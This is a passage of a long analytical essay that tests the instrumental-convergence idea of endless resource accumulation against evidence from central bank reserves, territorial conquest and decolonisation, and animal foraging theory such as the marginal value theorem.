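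The calculation may also underestimate the best level of reserves, because it assumes that reserves soften a crisis without making one less likely. If large reserves deter lenders from panicking, they are worth more than the calculation implies.

### Precaution or cheap exports?

Some economists think Asian governments accumulated reserves mostly as a by-product of promoting exports, not mainly to protect themselves. A central bank that buys dollars with its own currency keeps that currency cheap, which helps exporters. This matters for the prediction that agents accumulate resources at others' expense, because exporters with a cheap currency take some of their sales from producers in other countries.

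*International Reserves* (Aizenman and Lee 2005, published in a journal in 2007) compared two explanations for reserves, export promotion and precaution, using data from 1980 to 2000. It measured export promotion by how fast a country's exports had grown and whether its prices were higher or lower than its income would predict. It tested precaution by checking whether reserves rose after the Mexican crisis of 1994 and the Asian crisis of 1997. The export measures had a detectable but near-zero effect on reserves, while the crises had a much larger one. China's reserves rose from about 10 percent of GDP in 1994 to about 16 percent in 1998–2000, and in the model, the crises account for 5 of those 6 percentage points.

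Aizenman and Lee's measure of precaution is crude because it picks up anything that changed after a crisis, but the regional pattern makes their interpretation more believable. Latin American countries built up reserves after the Mexican crisis while Asian countries didn't, and the reverse happened after the Asian crisis. A worldwide change in fashion or finance would probably have affected both regions each time.

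A bigger limitation is that the data end in 2000, when China had about $166 billion in reserves. China had almost $4 trillion by 2014, so the test covers only a small part of the largest accumulation by any state. Rodrik also thinks precaution was the main motive in most countries, but he accepts that export promotion clearly mattered in China.

### Protecting the banks

By the early 2000s, many countries had far more reserves than they needed to cover their short-term foreign debt, which is the standard set by the Guidotti-Greenspan rule. Obstfeld, Shambaugh and Taylor (2010), in *Financial Stability, the Trilemma, and International Reserves*, argue that this rule leaves out a country's own savers, who are the most likely to flee. In a panic, savers withdraw their money from local banks and exchange it for dollars. The central bank then has to support the banks and the currency at the same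 time, which Obstfeld and colleagues call a double drain.

A rough calculation shows that savers can drain a country's reserves faster than foreign lenders can. If exporters keep all their earnings abroad and foreigners refuse to renew any short-term loans, a typical emerging economy might lose reserves worth 1 percent of GDP a week. If savers try to move half the country's bank deposits and cash abroad within a week or two, the loss could be 5 to 10 percent of GDP a week. Something like this happened in Argentina in 2001, when the central bank lost $1.7 billion, a tenth of its reserves, on November 30 alone.

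If governments want to guard against a double drain, reserves should rise with *broad money* (roughly all the cash and bank deposits in a country) and be larger where people can easily move money abroad. Obstfeld and colleagues found both patterns in data on 134 countries from 1980 to 2004. A developing country that went from well below to well above average on both measures would roughly double its reserves relative to GDP. Countries with more short-term foreign debt didn't hold more reserves, although the Guidotti-Greenspan rule implies they should.

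The model fits China fairly well up to about 2002. China's broad money rose from 27 percent of GDP in 1979 to 150 percent in 2004, so the amount that savers could try to take abroad grew much faster than the economy. But the model leaves a substantial part of China's reserves unexplained in 2003 and 2004. For emerging economies as a group, it accounts for a little over $1.1 trillion of the roughly $1.6 trillion in reserves they held in 2004. An older model based mainly on trade and income accounts for about $880 billion.

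Countries with trade surpluses also had larger reserves, as the export explanation implies, but allowing for this hardly changed the other results. Countries could have both motives, since a central bank that buys dollars to help exporters is also better protected against a bank run.

A target based on broad money rises as a country's banks grow, so a state can accumulate reserves for decades while staying at its target. Governments may also raise their targets in response to what others hold. In a 2011 paper on how much countries need, the IMF warned that comparing countries with their peers probably amplifies the upward trend, because what each country considers adequate rises with the reserves of the others. This is close to Simon's point that a satisficer's aspiration level can rise.

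### The cost of holding reserves

A country that holds reserves gives up better uses of the money. In Rodrik's example, a company borrows $1 million abroad for less than a year. Following the Guidotti-Greenspan rule, the central bank buys $1 million of reserves, then sterilizes the purchase by selling government bonds at home. The country as a whole has borrowed at a high rate and lent the money back abroad at a low one, leaving nothing extra to invest in factories or roads.

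Rodrik assumes a gap of about 5 percentage points between the two rates and counts only reserves beyond three months of imports. In 2004, developing countries' reserves covered 8 months of imports and were worth almost 30 percent of GDP, so the excess was about five-eighths of their reserves, or 19 percent of GDP. At 5 percent a year, holding that excess cost nearly 1 percent of GDP annually, compared with about 0.2 percent of Mexico's GDP for its main anti-poverty program.

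That may still be a reasonable price. Rodrik estimates that meeting the Guidotti-Greenspan rule lowers the yearly chance of a sharp reversal in foreign lending by 10 percentage points. If a crisis costs 10 percent of GDP, the protection is worth about 1 percent of GDP a year, and more to a cautious government.

Rodrik is puzzled that countries didn't try harder to reduce their need for reserves. They could have discouraged short-term foreign borrowing, as Chile did in the 1990s with controls on foreign capital. Instead, short-term debt in the 18 emerging economies rose slightly between 1990 and 2004, from 5.4 to 6.1 percent of their combined GDP, while reserves rose from 4.8 to 22.5 percent. Rodrik suspects that limits on borrowing would have hurt powerful financial interests, whereas buying reserves offended nobody. If he is right, governments accumulated reserves because that route to safety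 met the least opposition, whereas the reasoning behind instrumental convergence would suggest that they'd choose the cheapest route.

According to Obstfeld and colleagues, studies that compare many countries have found no reliable link between the cost of holding reserves and the amount governments hold. The link may still exist, because the cost is hard to measure. But Graham and Leary had similar trouble finding an effect of interest rates on corporate cash, and in both cases the cost of holding the asset seems to restrain accumulation less than simple models imply.

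### Floating currencies and swap lines

When many rich countries let their currencies float after 1973, the world's reserves did not noticeably shrink relative to output. In principle, a country that lets its currency float freely needs no reserves, because its central bank never has to defend an exchange rate. But few governments will let their currency fall without limit, and Obstfeld and colleagues found that emerging economies with floating currencies held about as much in reserves as those with fixed ones.

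Another reason rich countries hold smaller reserves is that most can borrow abroad in their own currency, so a fall in its value doesn't make their debts harder to repay. Their reserves have averaged about 4 percent of GDP since 1990. Japan is an exception and holds more than Obstfeld and colleagues' model can explain.

A central bank can also borrow foreign currency through a *swap line*, an agreement to exchange its own currency for another central bank's and reverse the exchange later. In December 2007 the Federal Reserve opened swap lines to offer dollars to the European and Swiss central banks. In October 2008 it extended lines of $30 billion each to Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea. South Korea had already spent heavily to defend its currency, and its reserves fell from $264 billion in March to about $200 billion in November.

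Since 2013 the Federal Reserve has had permanent swap lines with the central banks of Canada, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and the euro area. It opened temporary lines with nine others during the pandemic. Most central banks have no such arrangement, and those that got temporary lines can't be sure of getting them again. Private credit is no more dependable. Aizenman and Lee note that the emergency credit lines Argentina arranged with commercial banks in the mid-1990s became unavailable as its crisis approached.

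Even a dependable credit line might not lead a country to hold fewer reserves. Rancière describes a country whose lenders panic only if its reserves and credit together fall below some threshold. If the country is too poor to reach the threshold with reserves alone, buying more won't prevent a panic. A credit line can make the threshold reachable, so that more reserves are worth buying. For companies, however, credit lines and cash seem to be substitutes.

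### China spends a quarter of its reserves

China's reserves peaked at $3.99 trillion in June 2014. A month earlier Premier Li Keqiang had called them a big burden, because the central bank created money to buy them, which could cause inflation. China's growth then slowed, and in August 2015 its central bank let the currency drop. Companies and savers rushed to move money abroad, and the central bank sold dollars to slow the currency's fall. By January 2017 reserves were just under $3 trillion. Some of the decline came from a stronger dollar, which lowered the dollar value of China's euro and yen assets, but most came from sales.

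This is how a precautionary reserve should work, and the episode looks much like the double drain that Obstfeld and colleagues described. It also shows how fast even a huge reserve can shrink. China limited its losses partly by making it harder to take money out of the country.

The central bank didn't rebuild its reserves to the old level. They stood at $3.38 trillion at the end of November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's forex reserves dip 0.62 pct in November* (2026). China's economy has roughly doubled in dollar terms since 2014, so its reserves have fallen from about 38 percent of GDP to less than 20 percent. An analyst quoted by Zhang (2026) in a Chinese business newspaper considered the reserves ample by several standards and expected them to stay around $3 trillion.

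On these figures, China's central bank, the largest accumulator, has stopped adding to its reserves, but other parts of the Chinese state are still accumulating foreign assets. State-owned banks now hold almost as many foreign assets as the central bank does, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026). Japan's public pension fund has $986 billion in foreign assets, close to the government's $1.1 trillion in reserves. Total reserves worldwide have changed little in ten years, while state banks and pension funds have bought more foreign assets. These institutions have their own purposes, such as paying pensions, so their assets can't simply be counted as reserves. Still, it would be premature to conclude from central bank holdings alone that these states have stopped accumulating foreign assets.

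### Russia's frozen reserves

Russia had about $630 billion in reserves, including gold, when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within days the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of this. Russia still owned the assets but couldn't sell them or spend the proceeds. It had prepared for sanctions by moving from dollars into euros, yuan and gold, but the European Union froze the euros, though it and its allies couldn't freeze the gold in Russia's own vaults.

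In 2010 Rancière wrote that one advantage of reserves over IMF credit is that they "cannot be seized." The allies' freeze of Russia's reserves is not strictly a seizure, but a government can't use frozen reserves in a crisis. Access to foreign assets depends on the cooperation of the countries that issue or store them. The risk of losing access is greatest for a government that expects to quarrel with those countries, and such a government would most want the money during a war.

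The freeze on Russia's reserves complicates the prediction that agents take from others when they would benefit. The allies could have confiscated the assets immediately but chose not to, partly because other governments might then have moved their own money elsewhere. In 2024 the allies agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and repay the loan from the assets' earnings, leaving the principal untouched. Their restraint therefore seems to have depended on how confiscation would affect them as well as on law.

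### The shift toward gold

A government that stores gold at home doesn't depend on anyone else to honor it. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average over the previous decade. In November 2026, China reported that its gold holdings had risen for the 25th month in a row, to 78.94 million ounces. The analyst quoted by Zhang attributes the purchases mainly to growing uncertainty about world politics and the monetary system.

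Gold made up 27 percent of central banks' reserve assets at the end of 2025, up from 20 percent a year earlier, according to European Central Bank figures that Zhang cites. This increase is a poor measure of how much gold central banks bought, because the price of gold rose by about 65 percent in 2025. If they had bought no gold and their other assets had kept the same value, gold's share would still have risen to about 29 percent.

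Gold pays no interest, and its price can fall quickly. The Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026) reported that the value of China's gold fell from $350 billion in August 2026 to $288 billion in November, even though the central bank bought more in between. A government that moves its reserves from bonds to gold accepts this risk in exchange for protection against having them frozen.

Central banks have moved away from the dollar more slowly. They held $13.22 trillion in foreign exchange reserves in the second quarter of 2026, 56.7 percent of it in dollars (EconoTimes, *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold*, 2026). Small changes in that share may not reflect any decision to sell dollars. Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025), in *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*, found that an apparent drop a year earlier came from exchange rates,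 since a weaker dollar makes every other currency's share look larger.

States may have changed their plans for reserves more than their holdings. *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars* (Mann, 2026) describes a survey of 90 central banks and state investment funds in which more said they would cut their dollar holdings over the next decade than said they would raise them. But an institution that replaces dollars with euros or gold does not necessarily reduce its total reserves.

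## Territory that states take and give up

Almost all habitable land already belongs to some state, and few states sell it, whereas a central bank can buy reserves from willing sellers. Territory is therefore a good test of the prediction that agents accumulate resources at others' expense when they benefit from doing so. Land is less flexible than dollars, but it brings people to tax, minerals to mine and distance from enemy armies, which help a government pursue most aims it might have.

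### Offensive realism

The political scientist John Mearsheimer's theory of *offensive realism* is the closest thing in the study of world politics to an instrumental convergence argument. In an interview with Booth, Wheeler and Williams (2006), published as *Conversations in International Relations*, he listed its five premises:

1. No authority stands above states, a condition he calls anarchy.
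2. Every great power has some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain what other states intend.
4. States want to survive.
5. Great powers act rationally.

A state under attack has nobody to call for help (premise 1), and any strong neighbor could attack it (premise 2). A neighbor that seems friendly may be hiding its plans or may change them (premise 3). A state that wants to survive and thinks ahead (premises 4 and 5) will therefore want to be stronger than its neighbors, but it can't know how much stronger it needs to be. Mearsheimer concludes that great powers look for chances to gain power at each other's expense until one becomes a *hegemon*, the only great power in its region. He thinks world domination is practically impossible without overwhelming nuclear superiority.

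The premises specify only one goal for a state, which is survival. Whatever else they want, a theocracy, a trading republic and a communist dictatorship should all seek power, much as Omohundro's chess robot should seek money. Hans Morgenthau, an earlier realist, thought that states struggle for power because people have an urge to dominate each other, which makes power a final goal. Mearsheimer treats power as a means to security. He has kept to this view, writing in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026) that great-power competition is endemic to the modern system of states.

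Glenn Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, points out that Mearsheimer's theory is milder than it sounds, because it predicts that great powers expand only when the benefits clearly exceed the costs and risks, and that when blocked they wait for a better moment. These conditions make the theory harder to refute, because a state that leaves its neighbors alone may just be waiting.

### Why expansion can backfire

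Kenneth Waltz, the best-known *defensive realist*, also starts from anarchy and the wish to survive, but he concludes that states should seek only an "appropriate" amount of power. If one state becomes too strong, the others will unite against it.

Suppose the strongest state in a region has 28 percent of the region's military power and its four neighbors have 18 percent each. The strongest state can expect to fight one neighbor at a time. If it then conquers enough land to reach 40 percent, the neighbors join forces against it.

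| Strongest state's share | Opponents it can expect | Their share | Its strength relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | One neighbor | 18% | 1.6 |
| 40% | All four | 60% | 0.7 |
| 60% | All four | 40% | 1.5 |
| 80% | All four | 20% | 4.0 |

The state is much safer with 28 percent than with 40, and slightly safer with 28 than with 60. It would be safer still with 80 percent, but to get there it has to pass through the range where the coalition can beat it. Waltz's advice makes sense for a state that would probably lose on the way, and Mearsheimer's for one that could get through that range quickly.

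Glenn Snyder describes the disagreement in similar terms. For Waltz, each addition to a state's power adds less security than the one before, until adding more isn't worth it. Mearsheimer implies that further gains become easier or more valuable as a state pulls ahead. Snyder compares Waltz's states to satisficers and Mearsheimer's to maximizers. He also argues that aggression doesn't follow from the five premises unless we add that states value security very highly. A state that also cares about other things may accept some danger and spend money on schools instead of security.

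Mearsheimer counts five modern attempts to dominate a region. The United States succeeded in the Americas, while coalitions defeated Napoleon's France, imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan. One success in five is a poor record for a strategy meant to ensure survival. Mearsheimer replies that attackers often win smaller wars, citing a count in which the state that started the war won 39 of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980. But the count doesn't measure whether the winners gained more than they lost.

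Other defensive realists see even less reason to expand. Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera think that conquest rarely benefits the conqueror. Charles Glaser argued in a 1994 article that a state can make itself safer by reassuring its rivals, since a frightened rival is more dangerous. If rivals can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, a country can show that it doesn't plan to invade by building border forts instead of long-range tanks. States can then reduce the uncertainty in Mearsheimer's third premise, and they have less need to prepare for the worst.

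Defensive realists still have to explain why Germany and Japan tried to expand. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder attributes it to domestic politics. The navy, the army, landowners and arms makers each want a different kind of expansion, so they support each other's projects, and the state takes on more enemies than any of them intended. Each group gets the whole benefit of its project, while taxpayers and conscripts bear most of the burden. Jensen described a similar problem in oil companies whose managers kept exploring with shareholders' money.

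### Whether conquest pays

Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) measures what conquerors gain by occupying industrial societies. Its cases include Nazi rule in Western Europe, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Liberman found that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal. Modern economies keep their wealth in banks, factories and railways, where an occupier can find it, and a modern police force can suppress resistance with few resources. Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White later estimated that France's payments to Germany came to more than a third of French output in 1941 and more than half in 1943.

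An occupation can also become less profitable over time. The Soviet Union stripped factories from eastern Germany after 1945, but by the 1970s it was selling oil to its Eastern European allies below the world price, partly to keep their governments stable.

These figures leave out much of what conquerors lose. Germany collected its payments from France for four years, and then the coalition that its conquests had provoked destroyed the Nazi regime. Liberman's cases end in 1989. Stephen Brooks has since argued that conquering a rich country now brings less than it used to, because its companies depend on foreign suppliers and on skilled workers who can leave.

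### Smaller conquests after 1945

*The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) reports that a state disappeared from the map every three years on average between 1816 and 1945. The Economist estimates that perhaps 1 percent of the world's people changed rulers through conquest in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940. Conquest on this scale has since become rare.

Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, found that around 80 percent of wars over territory before 1945 moved a border, compared with 30 percent afterward. He credits much of the change to a shared norm against redrawing borders by force. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, for example, a US-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Hensel and Frederick, in *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims*, found that as the norm grew stronger, states made fewer new territorial claims and settled fewer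 existing ones by conquest.

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, challenges this account with more complete data. Attempts to conquer whole states did become rare, but attempts to take small pieces of territory remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognized. Before 1945, states often started a war and then occupied large areas. Now they more often use a *fait accompli*, seizing a small place quickly and betting that its owner won't fight to get it back. They increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison.

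Seizures of empty, undefended places haven't declined as other seizures have, so Altman concludes that states are mainly avoiding actions likely to start a war, rather than obeying a rule against taking land. This fits the prediction about taking from others quite well, because states still take land where they expect little resistance. But these seizures add almost nothing to a state's resources. The Economist left small islands and unpopulated areas out of Altman's data and found that violent attempts to take territory had fallen from about one a year after the First World War to almost none.

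Other explanations are possible. *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney, 2024) attributes the change to the belief that war itself is illegitimate, which could also explain why declarations of war and peace treaties have declined. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) finds restraints on conquest among the imperial powers of the 19th century, so the change after 1945 may have been less sudden than it looks. Nuclear weapons and American alliances also date from the 1940s, and both made large conquests more dangerous. States still fight over territory, which was at issue in 85 percent of the deadly conflicts between states since 1945, according to research cited by War on the Rocks.

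### Britain leaves its empire

Between 1945 and 1965, the number of people under British rule outside the United Kingdom fell from about 700 million to about 5 million, 3 million of them in Hong Kong. Few agents have given up so much so quickly, and Britain's reasons for doing so changed over those 20 years.

India, by far the largest colony, had become less useful to Britain. British exports of cotton cloth to India fell by about 90 percent between 1913 and 1938, as Indian and Japanese mills took over the market and India gained control of its tariffs. Britain had long used the Indian army at India's expense, but in 1939 it agreed to pay most of the extra cost of using it abroad. By the end of the war, Britain owed India about £1.3 billion.

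India was also becoming harder for Britain to control. A few thousand British officials and officers had governed it with the help of many more Indian clerks, police and soldiers, and nationalists were persuading many of those Indians to stop helping. In 1942 the government needed 57 army battalions to put down the Quit India movement, and it arrested more than 60,000 people. In February 1946 about 20,000 Indian sailors mutinied. Britain was meanwhile borrowing $3.75 billion from the United States to pay for imports. In February 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee announced that Britain would leave by June 1948, and it left that August. Between several hundred thousand and two million people died in the violence that accompanied the partition of India and Pakistan.

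Attlee's Labour Party had favored Indian self-government before the war, so changed values also contributed to Britain's withdrawal from India. But the same ministers sent troops to fight a communist uprising in Malaya in 1948. They promised Malaya eventual self-government, but its rubber and tin earned dollars that Britain badly needed, and it was small enough to hold. Since the same ministers made both decisions, the colonies' value to Britain and the difficulty of holding them probably explain more of the difference than values do.

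In 1957 Prime Minister Harold Macmillan asked officials for something like a profit-and-loss account for each colony. They reported that the economic arguments for keeping and leaving the colonies were fairly evenly balanced, and that the decision should rest on political and strategic considerations. Britain gave up most of its African colonies over the next seven years, so it can't have left simply because they were losing money.

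A scandal in Kenya shows how values can make a colony harder to control. Britain had been fighting the Mau Mau rebellion there since 1952, and in 1959 guards at the Hola detention camp beat 11 prisoners to death. Members of Parliament from both main parties condemned the killings. Colonial forces had killed far more people in earlier decades with less political damage at home. A government whose voters object to such methods has to use more expensive ones or make concessions. British ministers had also watched France send around half a million troops to Algeria without ending the revolt.

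In 1968 Britain announced that it would withdraw its forces from the Persian Gulf, and it gave up its position there even though the ruler of Abu Dhabi offered to pay much of the cost of keeping them. Denis Healey, the defense secretary, refused the offer, saying that British soldiers should not become mercenaries. The government was also cutting welfare spending and needed to show its supporters that it was cutting military commitments too.

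Portugal was one of the poorest countries in Western Europe, yet it fought to keep Angola, Mozambique and Guinea until 1974, when the wars were taking about 40 percent of the government's budget and its own officers overthrew the regime. If cost alone decided the matter, Portugal should have left Africa early. But it was a dictatorship whose leaders regarded the colonies as part of the nation and couldn't be voted out. Portugal's late withdrawal is therefore hard to explain without considering its rulers' aims and the people they had to answer to.

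States that gave up land sometimes kept the benefits it had provided. British companies kept their Malayan rubber estates after independence in 1957, and Britain kept military bases in several former colonies. A state that can buy rubber has less reason to govern the people who produce it. The British case is therefore strong evidence against endless accumulation of territory, but weaker evidence against endless accumulation of resources.

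### Russia's war on Ukraine

Russia's war on Ukraine shows that some states still expand by force. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022. That September it announced the annexation of four more regions, none of which it fully controlled.

The war was still going on in early December 2026, and Russia held roughly a fifth of Ukraine. Cole (2026), in *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted*, reported that the front line hardly moved between May and November and that Russia lost more ground than it gained in September and October. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, recorded another small net loss for Russia in the last week of November.

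In November, Russia and Ukraine held their first talks since February, in Abu Dhabi. They agreed in principle to exchange 1,000 prisoners each but made no progress on territory (Dixon and Beznosiuk, 2026, *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027*). Russia demands all of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, including the parts it has failed to capture. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, is willing to freeze the war along the current line. He estimated that Russia still wants about 6,000 square kilometers and warned that it would lose a million troops taking that land (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands*). American, European and Ukrainian officials were preparing for further talks in early December (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*).

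Zelensky has an obvious interest in making the loss sound serious. But 6,000 square kilometers is about 1 percent of Ukraine and less than 0.04 percent of Russia's area, so Russia can hardly want it as general-purpose land. It does have military value because it includes a chain of heavily fortified cities.

Mearsheimer blames the war mainly on NATO's expansion, which he thinks Russia saw as a threat to its survival. If Russia wanted security, the invasion has so far backfired in the way Waltz would expect. Finland and Sweden joined NATO, more than doubling the alliance's land border with Russia, and Western governments froze about half of Russia's reserves. Vladimir Putin apparently expected a quick victory, so invading may still fit the prediction that agents take from others when they expect to profit. That prediction explains the years of fighting since then much less well. A leader who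 has staked his position on winning may keep fighting because stopping would be dangerous for him, even if it would be better for the country.

### Leaders' aims and their opportunities

Strong states don't usually take land from weak neighbors, so opportunity alone doesn't explain expansion. In 1848 American troops occupied Mexico City, and some politicians wanted to annex the whole country. The United States took roughly half of Mexico's territory, most of it thinly populated. The army could have taken more, but Senator John C. Calhoun and others opposed this because they didn't want millions of nonwhite Mexicans as fellow citizens. Richard Maass argues in *The Picky Eagle* (2020) that American leaders repeatedly rejected annexations for similar racist reasons.

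The United States also did not invade Canada in the 20th century, although Canada had plenty of land, oil and timber and no realistic way to defend itself. This looks like a counterexample to the prediction about taking from others. A defender of the prediction could reply that the United States could buy what it wanted from Canada, and that an occupation would have cost more than it brought in. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that American leaders reasoned this way, and most of them don't seem to have considered an invasion at all.

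Research on motives also suggests that aims matter. Richard Ned Lebow's *Why Nations Fight* (2010) classified the motives behind wars involving great or rising powers since 1648. Standing, meaning rank and respect among states, accounted for 58 percent of the motives, security for 18 percent and material interests for 7 percent. Classifying motives takes judgment because leaders seldom give their real reasons and may have several. *Why Nations Still Fight* (2026) uses a new dataset of every significant use of force between states since 1945 and confirms some of the earlier findings.

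Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that the material or ethnic value of disputed land mostly doesn't explain which disputes led to seizures after 1945. They argue that those responsible often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and that military officers may do so to advance their careers. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and also emphasizes image, domestic politics and officers' ambitions. These motives resemble the status-seeking that Bostrom noticed in people, but they don't support the idea that states take land because it is useful for almost any goal.

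A new leader can change a state's behavior faster than its opportunities change. Soviet troops crushed uprisings in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev still had around half a million soldiers in Eastern Europe, but he let its communist governments fall. The Soviet economy was in trouble and the region had become expensive to support, so any leader would have faced pressure to cut costs, but a different one could probably have held the region for some years longer.

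Russia's choice of target in 2022 is also easier to explain by Putin's aims than by a desire for resources. Kazakhstan has more than four times as much land as Ukraine, far more oil, the world's largest uranium industry and a much weaker army. It also has a large Russian minority and no Western allies committed to defending it, although China might have objected to an invasion. A government that wanted the most resources with the least resistance would have had good reason to consider Kazakhstan first. Putin instead invaded Ukraine, after writing in 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people.

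## When foraging animals stop feeding

An animal's final goal is often easier to establish than a government's. Natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring, so biologists can treat reproduction as every animal's final goal, even if the animals don't have it in mind. Because they share this goal, comparing sparrows with squirrels can't show whether agents with different goals accumulate resources alike. Animals are more useful for studying when an agent stops gathering resources, because researchers can hide a known amount of food, let an animal eat and count what is left.

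Animals often leave food uneaten. An animal that leaves because it can eat faster somewhere else is doing what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, but one that leaves because it has had enough is evidence against the prediction that accumulation has no stopping point. We can't tell from the leftovers alone why the animal left.

### Energy as a stand-in for offspring

Nobody can measure how many more chicks a bird will raise because it ate a particular caterpillar. *Optimal foraging theory*, the mathematical study of how animals should feed, instead uses a measure that is easier to obtain than the number of offspring, called a currency. Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov write in *Optimal foraging* that the currency is usually energy, and they credit the term to a 1971 paper by the ecologist Thomas Schoener. The standard models assume that an animal gets as much energy per minute as it can,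 averaged over a long period, after subtracting the energy it spends feeding.

This makes sense if animals that feed faster have more offspring, perhaps because they have more energy for eggs or more time for courtship. It also assumes that extra energy always helps, much as Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumed that resources never hurt. Because these models assume that an animal won't eat its fill and stop, we can't use them to find out whether it will.

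### The marginal value theorem

In 1976 the biologist Eric Charnov worked out when an animal should leave a patch of food that it is using up. Suppose a bird feeds on berries in identical bushes and takes *T* minutes to fly from one to the next. After *t* minutes in a bush it has eaten an amount *g*(*t*), which rises more and more slowly as the remaining berries get harder to find. Each bush takes *t* + *T* minutes, including the flight, so the bird's average intake per minute is *g*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*).

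Staying a little longer raises this average as long as the bush is yielding more per minute than the average, and lowers it once the bush is yielding less. The bird should therefore leave when

*g*′(*t*) = *g*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*),

where *g*′(*t*) is the current yield of the bush. In Charnov's words, which Dunning, in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, quotes, intake has then fallen to the "average capture rate for the habitat." This is the *marginal value theorem*. The average includes the time spent flying, when the bird eats nothing.

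Suppose the bird has eaten *t*/(*t* + 4) of a bush's berries after *t* minutes. Its current yield is then 4/(*t* + 4)² of the bush per minute. This equals the average yield over feeding and travel time when *t*² = 4*T*, where *T* is the travel time in minutes, so the best stay is 2√*T* minutes.

| Travel time | Best stay | Share left uneaten | Bushes' worth of berries eaten per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
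| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 2/3 | 6.7 |
| 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 1/2 | 3.8 |
| 16 minutes | 8 minutes | 1/3 | 1.7 |

The bird that leaves the most food in each bush eats the most overall. If it stayed 8 minutes when the next bush was only a minute away, it would eat two thirds of the food in each bush, but a third less per hour than it does by leaving sooner.

The bird also never gets full. If every bush held twice as many berries, the bird would stay as long as before and eat twice as much. *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* derives the same result for patches whose yield falls exponentially, where the best length of stay doesn't depend on how much food the patches start with. An animal that followed the theorem all day would be a good example of an agent with no stopping point, no matter how much food it left behind.

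According to *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, biologists have also used the theorem to study how long males should mate and how long a virus should multiply inside a bacterium before bursting it.

### Do animals leave on time?

The theorem's clearest success is in predicting the effect of travel time. In 1977 Richard Cowie let great tits, small woodland birds, feed in an aviary with several equally good patches, and varied the time and effort of travel between them. As predicted, the birds stayed longer in each patch when travel took longer. Stephens (1990) wrote in *Foraging Theory* that this pattern had held in practically every study that looked for it, and knew of only two that conflicted with it in any way.

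Exact predictions did much worse. Stephens and John Krebs reviewed 125 studies of foraging models and found only 11 clear numerical matches, although about 64 percent of the studies hadn't been designed to look for one. Stephens drew a weaker conclusion, that animals tend to choose options that give them more food in less time.

Animals also stay too long more often than they leave too early. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, compared 26 studies with the theorem's numerical predictions. Animals usually stayed too long in 19 and usually left too early in only two. Cowie's great tits made both mistakes but more often stayed too long. Bluegill sunfish stayed on average 4 to 157 percent longer than predicted, depending on the conditions. Some predictions were close, as in an experiment where 11 of 12 starlings stayed for the predicted time.

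Rats also stayed in food patches too long, on average, in every condition tested in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025). The best stay was 89 seconds when travel between patches was short and 147 seconds when it was long. The rats' first visits were about right or too short, but later visits grew longer, in some conditions to nearly twice the best length.

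An animal that overstays gets less food than it could, so it isn't simply maximizing its intake. Hunger may affect how long it stays. Nonacs cites an experiment in which blue jays overstayed more if researchers had fed them beforehand, as we would expect if a well-fed bird loses little by wasting time. Impatience could also contribute. Stephens describes experiments in which animals preferred a small reward soon to a larger one later, even though both choices took the same total time. An impatient animal would put off leaving a patch because it can eat there now but would have to travel before eating at the next one.

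### Food that fear leaves behind

Nonacs thinks the marginal value theorem mainly leaves out predators and the animal's own condition. He simulated animals that could starve or be killed, and that had a 5 percent chance of dying each time they moved. A new patch might also hide a predator, so the longer an animal had been in a patch without being attacked, the safer it probably was there. Animals that followed the theorem lived about a fifth as long as those that took danger and their own energy reserves into account. When he made the danger constant and removed the extra risk of moving, they lived 98 percent as long.

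The longer-lived animals stayed in patches longer than the theorem's optimal time because moving was dangerous. They gave up some food for safety, which is sensible for survival but doesn't maximize resources. Real animals may overstay for the same reason, though this explanation is less obvious for laboratory rats.

Danger can also make an animal leave early. In 1988 the ecologist Joel Brown proposed that an animal should stop feeding in a patch when its harvest rate no longer covers the sum of

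1. the energy it spends on feeding there,
2. the danger from predators, and
3. the value of whatever else it could be doing.

Brown expressed all of these as amounts of energy. The *giving-up density* is the amount of food left when the animal stops feeding. A researcher can measure it by mixing a known number of seeds into a tray of sand, leaving the tray out overnight and sifting out what remains.

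Suppose a tray holds 100 seeds, and the share an animal has eaten after *t* minutes is again *t*/(*t* + 4). A mouse feeding under a bush is safe, but it needs 1 seed a minute to make up for its effort and missed opportunities. It should leave after 16 minutes, when its harvest has fallen to that rate and 20 seeds remain. In the open, where an owl might catch it, suppose the mouse needs another 3 seeds a minute to make up for the danger. It should then leave after 6 minutes, when 40 seeds remain, so the danger leads it to leave 20 more seeds in the tray.

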